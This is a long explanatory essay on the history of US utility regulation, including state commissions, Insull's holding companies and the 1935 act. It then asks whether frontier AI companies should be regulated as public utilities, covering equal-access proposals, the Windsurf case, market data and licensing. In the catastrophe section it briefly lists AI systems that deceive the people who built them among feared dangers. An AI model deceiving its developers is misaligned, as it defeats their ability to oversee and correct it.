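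Rossi and Ricks's *Foreword to Revisiting the Public Utility* (2018) lists this among the inefficiencies that turned many economists against price regulation. But the inefficiency depends on the gap between the two percentages. If the commission permitted a return of 5 percent, the company would avoid building even plants that customers needed. The commission can also refuse to add a wasteful plant to the rate base, if it can tell that the plant is wasteful.

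### Whether the commissions helped customers

Stigler and Friedland (1962) made the first attempt to measure what commissions did. They compared census figures for electric companies in states with and without commissions and found no evidence that commissions lowered electricity prices. Their study did more than any other to persuade economists that regulation achieved nothing, but it was weaker than its reputation. Lyon and Wilson (2012) note in *Capture or contract?* that Friedland later discovered the original article had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten, although the corrected effect was still only marginally significant.

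Gregg Jarrell, another economist, pointed out in 1978 that companies outside the commissions' reach were still regulated through city franchises. He found that in 1912 electricity prices in the states that acted early were 46 percent lower than in those that acted later, gross profits were 38 percent lower, and output was 23 percent higher. If legislators had been trying to curb monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Jarrell inferred that companies in the early states wanted to escape competition.

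He then looked at what happened after the commissions took over. Geddes reports that prices in the early states rose by 25 percent and profits by 40 percent. Average national prices fell by a fifth between 1912 and 1917, so these are probably increases relative to other states, where prices fell faster. Some of the change might have happened anyway, since unusually low prices tend to drift back towards the average.

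Low prices can also mean that city councils were taking the companies' quasi-rents, the income a company can lose without shutting down. Two later studies tested this by estimating what made a state without a commission more likely to create one in a given year. Christopher Knittel found in 2006 that states were more likely to do so when prices were low, but also when generating capacity was short and a small share of homes had electricity. This suggests that states wanted companies to build more. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that states with more capacity per person acted earlier, presumably because their companies had more to lose. The two findings seem to conflict, though an industrial state could have a lot of capacity for its population and still be short of power.

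Lyon and Wilson tested whether companies built more once a state had a commission, as the bargain view predicts. They used the census of electric companies, taken every five years from 1902 to 1937, to measure how much private generating capacity grew in each state. They allowed for growth in cities and factories, how heavily companies used their existing plants, the state's existing capacity, and lasting differences between states.

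Electric companies built less capacity in states with commissions. In states without them, capacity grew by an average of 117 percent every five years. Lyon and Wilson estimate that a commission reduced this by about 51 percentage points in a state with average urban growth. They calculate that by 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity without its commission, California 195 percent more, and slow-growing New Hampshire only 2 percent more. They conclude that companies used their influence over commissions to keep prices high, and therefore needed fewer plants.

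This is the best evidence for capture in the history of the electric industry, but it has some weaknesses. In the simple averages, city-owned plants also grew more slowly in states with commissions, even though they had no shareholders who would gain from scarcity, so something besides company influence may have slowed building there. By the 1920s the comparison also relied on about a dozen states without commissions, many of them rural and starting from very little. Lyon and Wilson also find that output grew more slowly, which is somewhat at odds with earlier work by Hausman and Neufeld.

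Jarrell also reported in 1979 that companies under state commissions valued their assets unusually highly in their accounts, which helps explain how influence could work through the formula. If the company in the example persuaded its commission that its plants were worth $180 million instead of $150 million, it could collect another $2.4 million a year without building anything. The bargain view may therefore be right about what companies and legislators expected from the commissions but wrong about what customers received before 1937.

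### Companies the states could not reach

Insull expanded beyond Chicago through a holding company, Middle West Utilities, founded in 1912. By the mid-1920s it served 32 states and supplied an eighth of the country's electricity and gas. States could regulate Middle West's local companies but not Middle West itself, because the law did not treat a company that only owned shares as a public utility. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that a state could not regulate the price of power sold wholesale across its border, which left regulation of those sales to Congress, as had happened with the railroads in 1886.

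Holding companies could borrow more cheaply than small-town companies and could afford better engineers. But they also sold engineering and management services to their own subsidiaries. If a subsidiary overpaid, the state commission might count the bill as an operating cost, and customers would pay it. State officials could not easily check what the services had cost the parent.

The groups were also fragile. They raised most of their money from bonds and from preferred shares, which promised a fixed payment but usually carried no vote, so a small investment in voting shares controlled all the companies below. Suppose a local company takes in $20 million a year and spends $12 million on operations and depreciation. It owes $4 million in fixed payments, which leaves $4 million for its voting shares. A holding company owns half of those shares and receives $2 million. It owes $1.4 million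 a year on the money it raised to buy them and keeps $600,000. If the local company's revenue falls by 6 percent and its costs stay the same, it has $2.8 million left for its voting shares. The holding company receives $1.4 million and owes all of it. A second holding company above it receives nothing and cannot pay its own lenders.

Insull's group had six layers below its two top companies. It also had many small investors, partly because he sold shares to his customers so that they would not support politicians who attacked him. The number of people in Illinois who owned utility shares or bonds rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921, and his publicity chief said the company was making sure that "the utility-baiting politician" knew about the increase.

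Insull first drew serious public anger over politics. In 1926 he gave nearly $160,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, chairman of the Illinois commission that regulated his companies. Insull said he only wanted to defeat an old enemy, the sitting senator, and his biographer, Forrest McDonald, thought Smith's record as a regulator made this believable. Smith won, but the Senate refused to seat him. Senator George Norris of Nebraska, who wanted the federal government to develop electric power, argued that Insull was trying to buy votes in the Senate. In 1928 senators ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. The investigation lasted seven years and produced 84 volumes of evidence.

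Insull's group collapsed before the investigators had finished. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, had been buying large blocks of Insull shares, and in 1930 Insull paid $56 million to buy him out. Insull borrowed part of the money from New York banks, using shares in his top companies as security. During the Depression the industry's revenue fell by only 6 percent, compared with 63 percent for manufacturers, but even the smaller fall was enough to stop cash from reaching the top of the group. Share prices dropped sharply in the autumn of 1931, and the banks took control.

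The group's 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders included many people who had thought electricity was a safe investment. According to one later calculation, the public lost $638 million, about 24 percent of what it held. Almost all the losses were in the holding companies and investment trusts rather than the local companies that ran the plants. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* counts 53 utility holding companies that went into receivership or bankruptcy after the 1929 crash. Insull had made investors of his customers to protect himself, but now they had a reason to oppose him. Franklin Roosevelt attacked him in the 1932 presidential campaign.

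### The law of 1935

The Public Utility Holding Company Act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the new federal regulator of financial markets, and get its approval before selling shares or buying other companies. Its harshest provision, which the industry called the "death sentence", limited each group to one geographically connected system with a simple structure. The House removed this provision under pressure from the companies. According to *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2014), the provision became law only after a scandal over the lobbying campaign. The holding companies had paid for the campaign with money from their local companies, which could recover the cost from customers.

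Enforcing the law took more than a decade after the vote. The companies refused to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. The SEC invited them to propose their own plans, but they proposed to keep what they had. In 1940 it began formal cases against the largest groups. In August 1942, for example, it ordered the dissolution of two companies belonging to Electric Bond and Share, which challenged the orders in the First Circuit case *American Power & L. Co. v. Securities and Ex. Com'n* (1944). The Supreme Court upheld the death sentence provision in 1946, and the SEC had nearly finished the work by 1952.

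Pérez-González found that 86 percent of local electric companies belonged to a holding company in 1935 and 41 percent in 1955. The share with more than two layers of owners above them fell from 64 percent to 2 percent. Few American regulators have forced such an expensive change on an industry that fought so hard. Some historians have credited a tax on dividends between companies with ending the utility groups, but *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* (Bank and Cheffins, 2010) concludes that the 1935 act ended them.

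Paul Mahoney thinks Congress attacked the wrong problem. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (2012) examines share prices around the main events in the bill's passage. If the holding companies had been robbing their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen when the bill became more likely to pass. Instead they fell, as did shares in the top companies, and both rose when the bill became less likely to pass. Mahoney concludes that outside shareholders had benefited from having a controlling owner.

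In a preliminary paper, Pérez-González studied what happened to 291 local companies between 1937 and 1960, after the break-up. A company's success might have affected whether its parent kept it, so he used distance instead, because the law forced groups to give up distant companies whether or not they were doing well. The companies that became independent were more productive, lost less power along their wires, grew faster and paid higher dividends. They did not charge more than companies that stayed in a group, and those from groups that had fought the law in court lowered their prices.

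The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Mahoney measured what investors expected in 1935, while Pérez-González measured what happened over the next 25 years. Investors may have expected severe harm from a law that critics called a death sentence. Shareholders could also have been gaining at the expense of customers, whose losses do not appear in share prices. Pérez-González's evidence is more useful for judging whether the public gained, though distant companies may have differed from nearby ones in other ways.

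### Public power as a yardstick

Roosevelt also wanted the federal government to sell electricity itself. In a 1932 campaign speech he called public power a "national yardstick" that would prevent extortion. The idea was that a commission has trouble judging a private company's costs because the company supplies the figures, but anyone can compare its prices with those of a public plant. Norris had been making such comparisons for years, and complained that some Americans paid up to fifteen times as much as Canadians. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power. In 1936 it passed a law to finance power lines in the countryside, where private companies had often declined to build.

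Bradley objects that the yardstick was false because public plants paid so little tax. In 1937 the tax rate was about 14 percent for private electric companies and under 2 percent for city-owned ones. If those are shares of revenue, a private company charging 5 cents a kilowatt-hour would keep 4.3 cents after tax, and a city plant could keep the same amount by charging about 4.4 cents. That difference of 0.6 cents would come from taxes, not from better management. Public plants could also borrow more cheaply.

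The comparison needs adjusting for these reasons, but it still gave a commission something to check a company's figures against. Bradley himself cites a study by Hausman and Neufeld that found city-owned plants used their inputs significantly more efficiently than private ones before commissions took over. He distrusts that result because he cannot see why public managers would have tried harder.

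### Rising costs, repeal and bribery

State commissions had an easy time for decades after the war. Larger generators kept making electricity cheaper, and average prices fell from about 1925 until 1970. Companies seldom asked for rate increases. Because their costs fell faster than commissions lowered their rates, they often earned more than they needed to attract investors. Customers, whose bills were shrinking in real terms, took little interest in rate cases.

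In the 1970s fuel prices, interest rates and construction costs all rose, and the companies had to ask for higher rates. Customers organised, elected officials supported them, and commissions began to refuse increases even where costs justified them. Some commissions would not let companies recover the cost of new power stations that customers turned out not to need. By 1981 the industry's average return on shareholders' money was nearly four percentage points below the interest rate on its new debt.

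If the companies had captured the commissions, the commissions should have protected them from this. Stigler's theory can explain it only if customers had newly organised, which they had. Lyon and Wilson cite a study by Lyon and John Mayo of nuclear power in the 1980s, which found that when a commission refused to let one company recover its costs, other owners of nuclear plants in the same state also cut their investment. The bargain view predicts this response. The commissions clearly had power over the companies by then, but they sometimes used it in ways that would hurt customers later.

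The 1935 act lasted until 2005. SEC staff had recommended repeal ten years earlier, and supporters argued that commissions and modern securities law had made the act unnecessary. Congress replaced it with a much weaker law that let federal and state regulators inspect holding companies' books. Writing just before the repeal, Cudahy and Henderson argued that officials had let the New Deal rules lapse during the 1990s boom, when the energy trader Enron was growing in much the way Insull had. In their view, politicians restrain an industry only after it has failed, not while it is making people rich.

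The state commissions outlived the act, and companies still try to influence them. Electric companies gave $115 million to state-level candidates and parties in the 2018 election cycle, according to *Power Play* (2023). The money may have rewarded politicians who already agreed with the companies, so the total does not measure how much influence it had.

Two recent criminal cases provide clearer evidence. In 2020 Commonwealth Edison, the company Insull formed, reached an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted arranging jobs, contracts and payments for associates of the speaker of the Illinois House and agreed to pay $200 million. One of the laws it wanted, passed in 2011, replaced much of the state commission's judgement about its rates with a formula.

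In Ohio, bribery reached the utility commission as well as the legislature. FirstEnergy, a group of electric companies, admitted in 2021 that it had bribed public officials and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. A jury later convicted the speaker of the Ohio House over a scheme involving about $60 million, which helped to pass a 2019 law that made customers subsidise two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become chairman of the commission, in return for his help once in office.

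These cases meet even the strict standard of Carpenter and Moss, who require proof that the industry intended to turn regulation to its own ends. They also show that it can be much easier to bypass a commission than to win it over, since both companies spent most of the money on legislators who could change the law. Federal prosecutors, not the state commissions, uncovered the schemes. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 but left customers paying to support two old coal plants for several more years.

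## Whether frontier AI companies resemble public utilities

Legislators set up the state commissions for businesses like electric companies, which households cannot easily leave and whose power stations last for decades. Frontier AI companies resemble these businesses in some ways but not others. The resemblance also varies across the AI industry, because a chatbot depends on chipmakers and data centre operators as well as the company that built the model.

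### The case for the comparison

Sitaraman argues that utility law never took a single form, so lawmakers would have to decide which parts of the AI industry need it and which tools suit each part. AI companies clearly resemble utilities in some ways. Most businesses want an AI model for some other purpose, such as writing software or processing insurance claims, much as a mill owner wanted electricity to turn machines. Like utilities, AI companies also sell a service rather than a good. A merchant who gets cheap steel can sell some of it to a neighbour who would have paid more, which limits how far a steel company can favour one customer over another. Answers from a model are harder to resell, so this limit is weaker for AI companies.

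The economic argument rests on the cost of training, the process of building a model from huge quantities of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, while answering one more question costs very little. If three companies each spend $10 billion training models that do roughly the same things, one company could have served everyone for a third of that total. For reasons like this, Tejas Narechania, Sitaraman's co-author, argued in 2022 that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly. The example assumes that the three models are interchangeable and that none of the companies learned anything from competing with the others.

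Sitaraman also responds to the complaint that regulation would stifle new products. He writes that much of utility law protected one business from another, and that people invest more readily in a business that uses a railroad or a power line if they can count on fair prices and reliable service.

### Chips, cloud computing, models and applications

The law professors Sitaraman and Narechania divide the AI industry into four layers. The bottom layer, chips, is the most concentrated. In 2023 Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the processors used in AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured them, and ASML, a Dutch company, was the only seller of the machines needed to make the smallest chips, at $150 million to $200 million each. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that chip companies should have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. But a chip is a good that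 its owner can resell, so this layer fits Sitaraman's own description of a utility poorly.

Cloud computing companies rent out the computers on which other companies train and run their models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of that business, according to *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025). Newcomers face enormous building costs, and customers who want to leave face exit fees and multi-year contracts. All three companies also offer their own models and have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission found that one big cloud company had moved a startup back in the queue for chips to supply a partner that makes models.

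The strictest remedy would be to bar cloud companies from operating in the layers above them, such as AI models. Congress imposed a similar rule on railroads in 1906, when the Hepburn Act stopped them from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, with one exception. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it would separate Google's models from its data centres, and Google is one of the few companies that can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sitaraman and Narechania also propose milder rules. Cloud companies would publish uniform prices, serve all customers on the same terms, and make it easy to switch providers, much as telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers. A government-owned cloud could give researchers and small companies an alternative.

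The cloud layer looks most like the old utilities, since the same three companies have dominated it for years and customers find it hard to leave. The model layer is harder to judge. Sitaraman and Narechania would apply equal-access rules there too, and they mention licences for some models. The legal scholar Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that regulators have overlooked the enormous datasets behind the models, which she thinks are becoming infrastructure themselves. Applications, the programs people use, have far more sellers, and the proposals mostly treat application makers as the customers who need protection.

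### Windsurf and equal treatment

On this argument, application makers need protection because the model companies also compete with them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a program that writes software. The startup Windsurf sold a rival program that ran on Claude by default. By April 2025 Windsurf was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, news reports said the two had reached a deal.

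Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" when allocating computing capacity. Two days after the notice, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, said more directly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for its competitors. The sale to OpenAI fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another company, Cognition, bought the rest.

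Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) tell this story in *AI Neutrality* to show what a model company can do to a business that depends on it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, published their proposal. They add a case from January 2026, when Anthropic reportedly restricted the use of Claude by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through the coding program Cursor, and so chose which of Cursor's customers could use its model freely. By May, SpaceX had acquired xAI and signalled that it would probably buy Cursor too, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. If it did, Cursor would have a reason to favour xAI's models over the others it offers.

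Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, access or reliability. They took the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, the law that gave the telegraph to the FCC. Their draft bill would also stop a model company from

- favouring its own applications, or companies it has invested in, when computing capacity is short;
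- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- using a customer's private business information to build a competing product;
- tying access to a model to the purchase of something unrelated.

Companies would have to publish their prices and their rules for refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service, as long as the terms were fair, and could refuse customers controlled by a foreign adversary.

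Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have protected Windsurf, though they think it would have. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to its other customers. The railroads won a case over a very similar phrase in 1897, which left the short-haul rule nearly useless for thirteen years. Anthropic also said its computing capacity was limited, and a regulator could not test that claim without the company's internal records. The commissioners who ruled on the Hell Gate Bridge similarly had to rely on the railroads for their facts.

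Antitrust law offers customers like Windsurf little help. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) cite a 2009 Supreme Court decision. Small internet companies had complained that AT&T charged them so much for its lines, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with them. So if the public wants model companies to treat their business customers equally, Congress or the states will probably have to pass a law requiring it.

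Still, Windsurf survived. By November 2025 its users could choose among more than twenty models from several companies, and its default model was based on Claude. Opponents of utility regulation begin their argument with this difference, since a farmer served by only one railroad had no such choice.

### Rivals, prices and switching

Adam Thierer argues in an article for the R Street Institute that AI should be left to competition. He describes a market as a discovery process, in which companies try different ideas and customers show which ones work. If government took a share in the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He mainly opposes public ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the big AI companies, and he accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His argument therefore gives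 little reason to oppose a rule on equal treatment. It is much stronger against price control, because a commission that sets prices must decide which costs to allow, and would have to judge whether a $10 billion training run had been sensible.

The evidence on competition is mixed. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that businesses are spending $177 billion a year to use AI. Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, drew on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses pay for direct access to models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent.

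*Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, an earlier Menlo release carried by National Law Review, reports that OpenAI's share of the market fell from half in 2023 to a quarter by the middle of 2025, when Anthropic led with 32 percent. No railroad lost its position so quickly. Rules written around OpenAI's dominance in 2023 would have targeted the wrong leader two years later. But the market has also become more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI together took 67 percent of this spending at the end of 2025 and 86 percent the following September, close to Western Union's share of the telegraph business.

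Ramzanali and Rajan call this pattern a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's power for a few months after releasing a better model. An application maker can go out of business in that time. They also worry that a short lead can become a lasting one, especially if models become better than people at improving models.

Which company leads depends on the measure. In August 2026, 162 businesses told VentureBeat which company's platform they mainly used to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. A third named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). An earlier survey of large companies, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56 percent. Outsiders had to rely on such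 sources because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was then publishing its accounts (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Railroad commissions could at least make companies open their books, and a regulator with that power could settle some of these arguments.

The evidence on switching also seems contradictory. Menlo found in 2025 that only 11 percent of teams had recently changed model providers. A year later, payment records from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, showed American firms moving easily between Anthropic and OpenAI as models, prices and data rules changed, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Both findings can hold because many firms buy models from more than one provider and can move most of their spending without dropping either. The a16z survey cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which roughly 85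 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about four in ten must have used both.

Agents may make it harder for businesses to switch AI providers. Of the businesses that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69 percent had made it their main one, and a company that has built its procedures on one platform will have to rebuild some of them to switch. The laundry that had bought electric machines was in the same position, though its machines lasted longer than most software does.

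Prices give the best evidence against treating model companies as monopolists. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the price of a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year by one estimate and thirteenfold by another. Companies price their models by the token, a piece of text usually no longer than a word. Matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and six cents in 2024. By contrast, Western Union's average price fell by less than three-quarters over 33 years.

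Part of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which trail the best closed models by some months. American businesses paid about 13 cents per million tokens for them in 2026, compared with 70 cents for closed models. Over the previous year, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent, but their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports that Anthropic earned more than any rival in July 2026 although its tokens cost more. So customers will pay several times as much for the most capable model. Open-weight models limit what a company can charge for last year's abilities much more than what it can charge for the newest ones.

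Narechania and Sitaraman predicted in 2024 that open models would not solve the problem, partly because someone still has to run them on the big cloud companies' computers. That point remains fair. They also warned that open models might quickly fall behind and fail to win many users, but that warning looks weaker now that such models handle nearly a fifth of business use.

They also dispute the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. The technology may change every few months, they argue, but the structure of the industry does not, and if lawmakers wait until they fully understand the technology, the companies will be too powerful to control. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), by a writer who works on AI infrastructure, argues that plans for public AI often describe the industry as it was six months earlier. Both have a point, but about different layers of the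 industry. The three big cloud companies of 2023 are still the big three, while the order among the model companies has changed twice.

### A power station that lasts a year

Even if a model company charged too much, rate-of-return regulation would suit it badly, because such regulation spreads the cost of an investment over the investment's whole life. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a power plant that will last forty years, and the commission allows an annual return of 8 percent. In the first year the company may collect $250 million for wear and $800 million for the return, a total of $1.05 billion on top of its running costs. The total falls a little each year.

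If another company spends $10 billion training a model that customers will abandon after a year, when better ones arrive, it has to recover the whole $10 billion in that year, plus $800 million for the return. The total of $10.8 billion is more than ten times what the power company needs from an investment of the same size.

A high first-year bill would not matter much if the commission could predict sales. Suppose it expects customers to use 10 quadrillion tokens and allows $1.08 per million, again on top of running costs. Six months later a competitor releases a better model and sales stop. The company has collected only $5.4 billion of the expected $10.8 billion, and no later customers will pay the rest. If the power company's sales fell by half for a year, it would be $525 million short, but the commission could spread that over the remaining 39 years at about $13.5 million a year before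 interest.

If the commission guesses the model's life wrongly, the result is no better. With an expected life of three years, it would allow about $4.1 billion in the first year, made up of $3.33 billion for wear and $800 million for the return. When customers left at the end of that year, $6.67 billion would remain on the company's books for a model nobody was buying. Either investors would lose that money or users of the company's next model would pay it. Electric commissions faced that choice in the 1970s and 1980s over power stations that customers turned out not to need, but such cases were rare, and a commission for AI would face the choice with nearly every model.

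Erring on the generous side would not help customers much either. If the model sold twice as well as expected, the company would collect $21.6 billion. Customers would have moved on to something else by the time the commission finished a hearing. The ICC took four years to give final approval to the Southern Railway's cheaper grain rates.

Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* observes that this kind of regulation works tolerably well when demand grows slowly and predictably. Demand for AI has grown neither slowly nor predictably, and a commission would have had trouble forecasting it. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the tokens passing through its marketplace, which connects customers to many companies' models, rose from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Yet Kharazian's *New Fronts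 in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses Ramp's records, reports that business spending on AI grew by only 1.65 percent in October.

The bargain view, which justifies a commission only where investments tie a company and its customers together, reaches a similar conclusion. Nearly all of the $10.8 billion would be quasi-rent, so a regulator could take it and the company would still keep the model running. But the company can sell to anyone with an internet connection and its customers can usually buy elsewhere, whereas a gasworks is tied to one city. Trucking was also not tied to one place, and regulating it mostly benefited the railroads. Data centres are closer to traditional utilities because they stay where they are built. For models, a more practical rule would require companies to publish their prices and charge everyone those prices, because a regulator could check this without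 knowing the companies' costs.

### Price, access and catastrophe

Legislators designed utility law mostly to deal with high and unequal charges. High prices are a weak reason to regulate model companies today. Unequal access is a better one, though it mostly hurts other technology companies. Western Union's business customers also had grievances, but there were never enough of them to move Congress.

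Many people have a different fear about AI, that it will cause a disaster. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) lists large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that deceive the people who built them. Fair prices would not prevent any of these. A utility commission that finds an overcharge can lower next year's rates to make up for it, but it has no such remedy for an epidemic.

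Some utility rules could make matters worse. A common carrier must serve everyone, while a careful AI company may need to turn some customers away. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public immediately because it considered the model too powerful. A strict duty to serve everyone equally would have made that decision unlawful, or at least easy to challenge in court. Ramzanali and Rajan include an exception for security and illegal activity, but they drafted it badly. Read literally, it relieves companies of any duty to protect against malicious use, though it was presumably meant to let them refuse service to prevent such use. Better wording could fix that, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a company had refused a customer because it feared an attack or a competitor.

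Of the tools used to regulate utilities, licensing bears most directly on safety, and Sitaraman and Narechania suggest it for some models. Their examples are airline pilots, nuclear power plants and medical systems that use AI. They would also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. A licence lets a regulator act before any harm occurs, which rate regulation was not designed to do. But the regulator has to know which models are dangerous enough to need a licence, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance.

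A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 shows how hard it is to define which AI models to regulate. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question after training. A small version, o1-mini, beat many bigger models at writing software, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The calculations are also hard to count. Training runs fail and restart, and companies use one model to produce the data that trains another, so a regulator would have to decide which calculations count.

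Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model. A law might cover any firm that spends more than a set amount on AI research in a year, which they expect would include five to ten American companies. The regulator could look at everything a covered company does, including how it protects its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. They compare this with the supervision of insurers and financial firms, whose products also change quickly. The 1935 law on electric holding companies is another precedent.

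Regulating by company avoids most of the arguments about counting and would spare small firms that merely use AI. It works less well against low-cost or foreign developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that ranked second among the 105 that the research group Epoch AI was tracking, at a fraction of its rivals' price. Chinese companies now receive 89 percent of what American businesses spend on open-weight models. Once a customer has downloaded such a model, no regulator can make its developer take it back, whereas an electric company could never have put its plant beyond a commission's reach.

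Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. They think the main task for now is to find out how large the dangers are, because experts disagree about them. Some railroad commissions, such as the one Charles Adams headed in Massachusetts, had the same limited job. A commission that gathered information about AI could teach the public a good deal, but it would fail the test of power unless Congress also let it stop a company from doing something.

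## What public anger at AI has produced so far

American voters expressed their anger at AI in the November 2026 elections, mostly over data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. They have gained much less control over the companies that make the models. Three states have approved laws on frontier AI, and the federal government tests new models only if their makers agree. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed two of the most detailed plans for further regulation.

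### What people want and fear

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents want more, as do 62 percent of people who use AI often. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

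People can want regulation without basing their votes on it. When Navigator Research asked which five issues the president and Congress should put first, 21 percent included AI and 61 percent included inflation. But only 7 percent had included AI in December 2025, and no other issue grew as much over the year. Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Reagan's railroad bill, by contrast, had the support of almost all southern and midwestern Democrats.

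When asked for their top two worries about AI, 44 percent of respondents chose safety and security, which included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. Economic harm, such as job losses, was chosen by 35 percent, as was harm to society, such as fake content. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes how fear for jobs is growing among the young in particular.

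Opinion has turned against data centres even faster. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares Pew Research Center surveys from January and August 2026. The share of adults who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent. The share rose from 38 to 50 percent for home energy costs and from 30 to 49 percent for the quality of life nearby. It also rose for the benefits companies usually promise a town, from 15 to 24 percent for jobs and from 12 to 21 percent for tax revenue.

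In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, 48 percent of them strongly (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). But few people claim to know much about data centres (CBS News, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*), so opinions that formed in eight months could change again.

### A data centre and its neighbours' electricity bills

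Whether a data centre raises other people's bills depends on what the electric company has to build for it and who pays. The company in the earlier rate example collects $60 million a year for 600 million kilowatt-hours, or ten cents each. A data centre now asks for another 200 million kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $10 million in fuel to generate.

If the company has idle generators, fuel is the only extra cost. The total cost rises to $70 million, but it is spread over 800 million kilowatt-hours, so the average price falls to 8.75 cents. Insull sold cheap power to an elevated railway for the same reason.

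If the company has no spare generators, it might build a $100 million plant that lasts 25 years. Depreciation adds $4 million a year and an 8 percent return adds $8 million, so with fuel, supplying the data centre costs $22 million a year. The average price rises to 10.25 cents, and a household's monthly bill rises from $120 to $123. If the data centre then closes, or never opens, the other customers still owe the $12 million a year for the plant. Their price rises to 12 cents, and the household's bill to $144.

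The state commission can prevent this by making the data centre promise to pay for the plant whether or not it uses the power. The half of Americans who blame data centres for high bills may therefore be right in some states but not in others.

Other complaints are harder to measure. *AI Needs a Grange*, a paper by Eli Lehrer and Francesca de Quesada Covey for the right-of-centre R Street Institute, says residents worry about their water, their land and whether the promised jobs will be good ones. It adds that almost all new data centres now recycle their cooling water, and that people then find new objections. One reason may be that many opponents also dislike who benefits. In Texas, where data centres pay no sales tax, an El Paso organiser complained that rural people saw the state claim it had no money for schools while giving billions to data centres.

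### The November elections

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Most of the measures changed zoning rules or city charters. Betz (2026) counts ten states involved in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, while Ruddock (2026) counts thirteen in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

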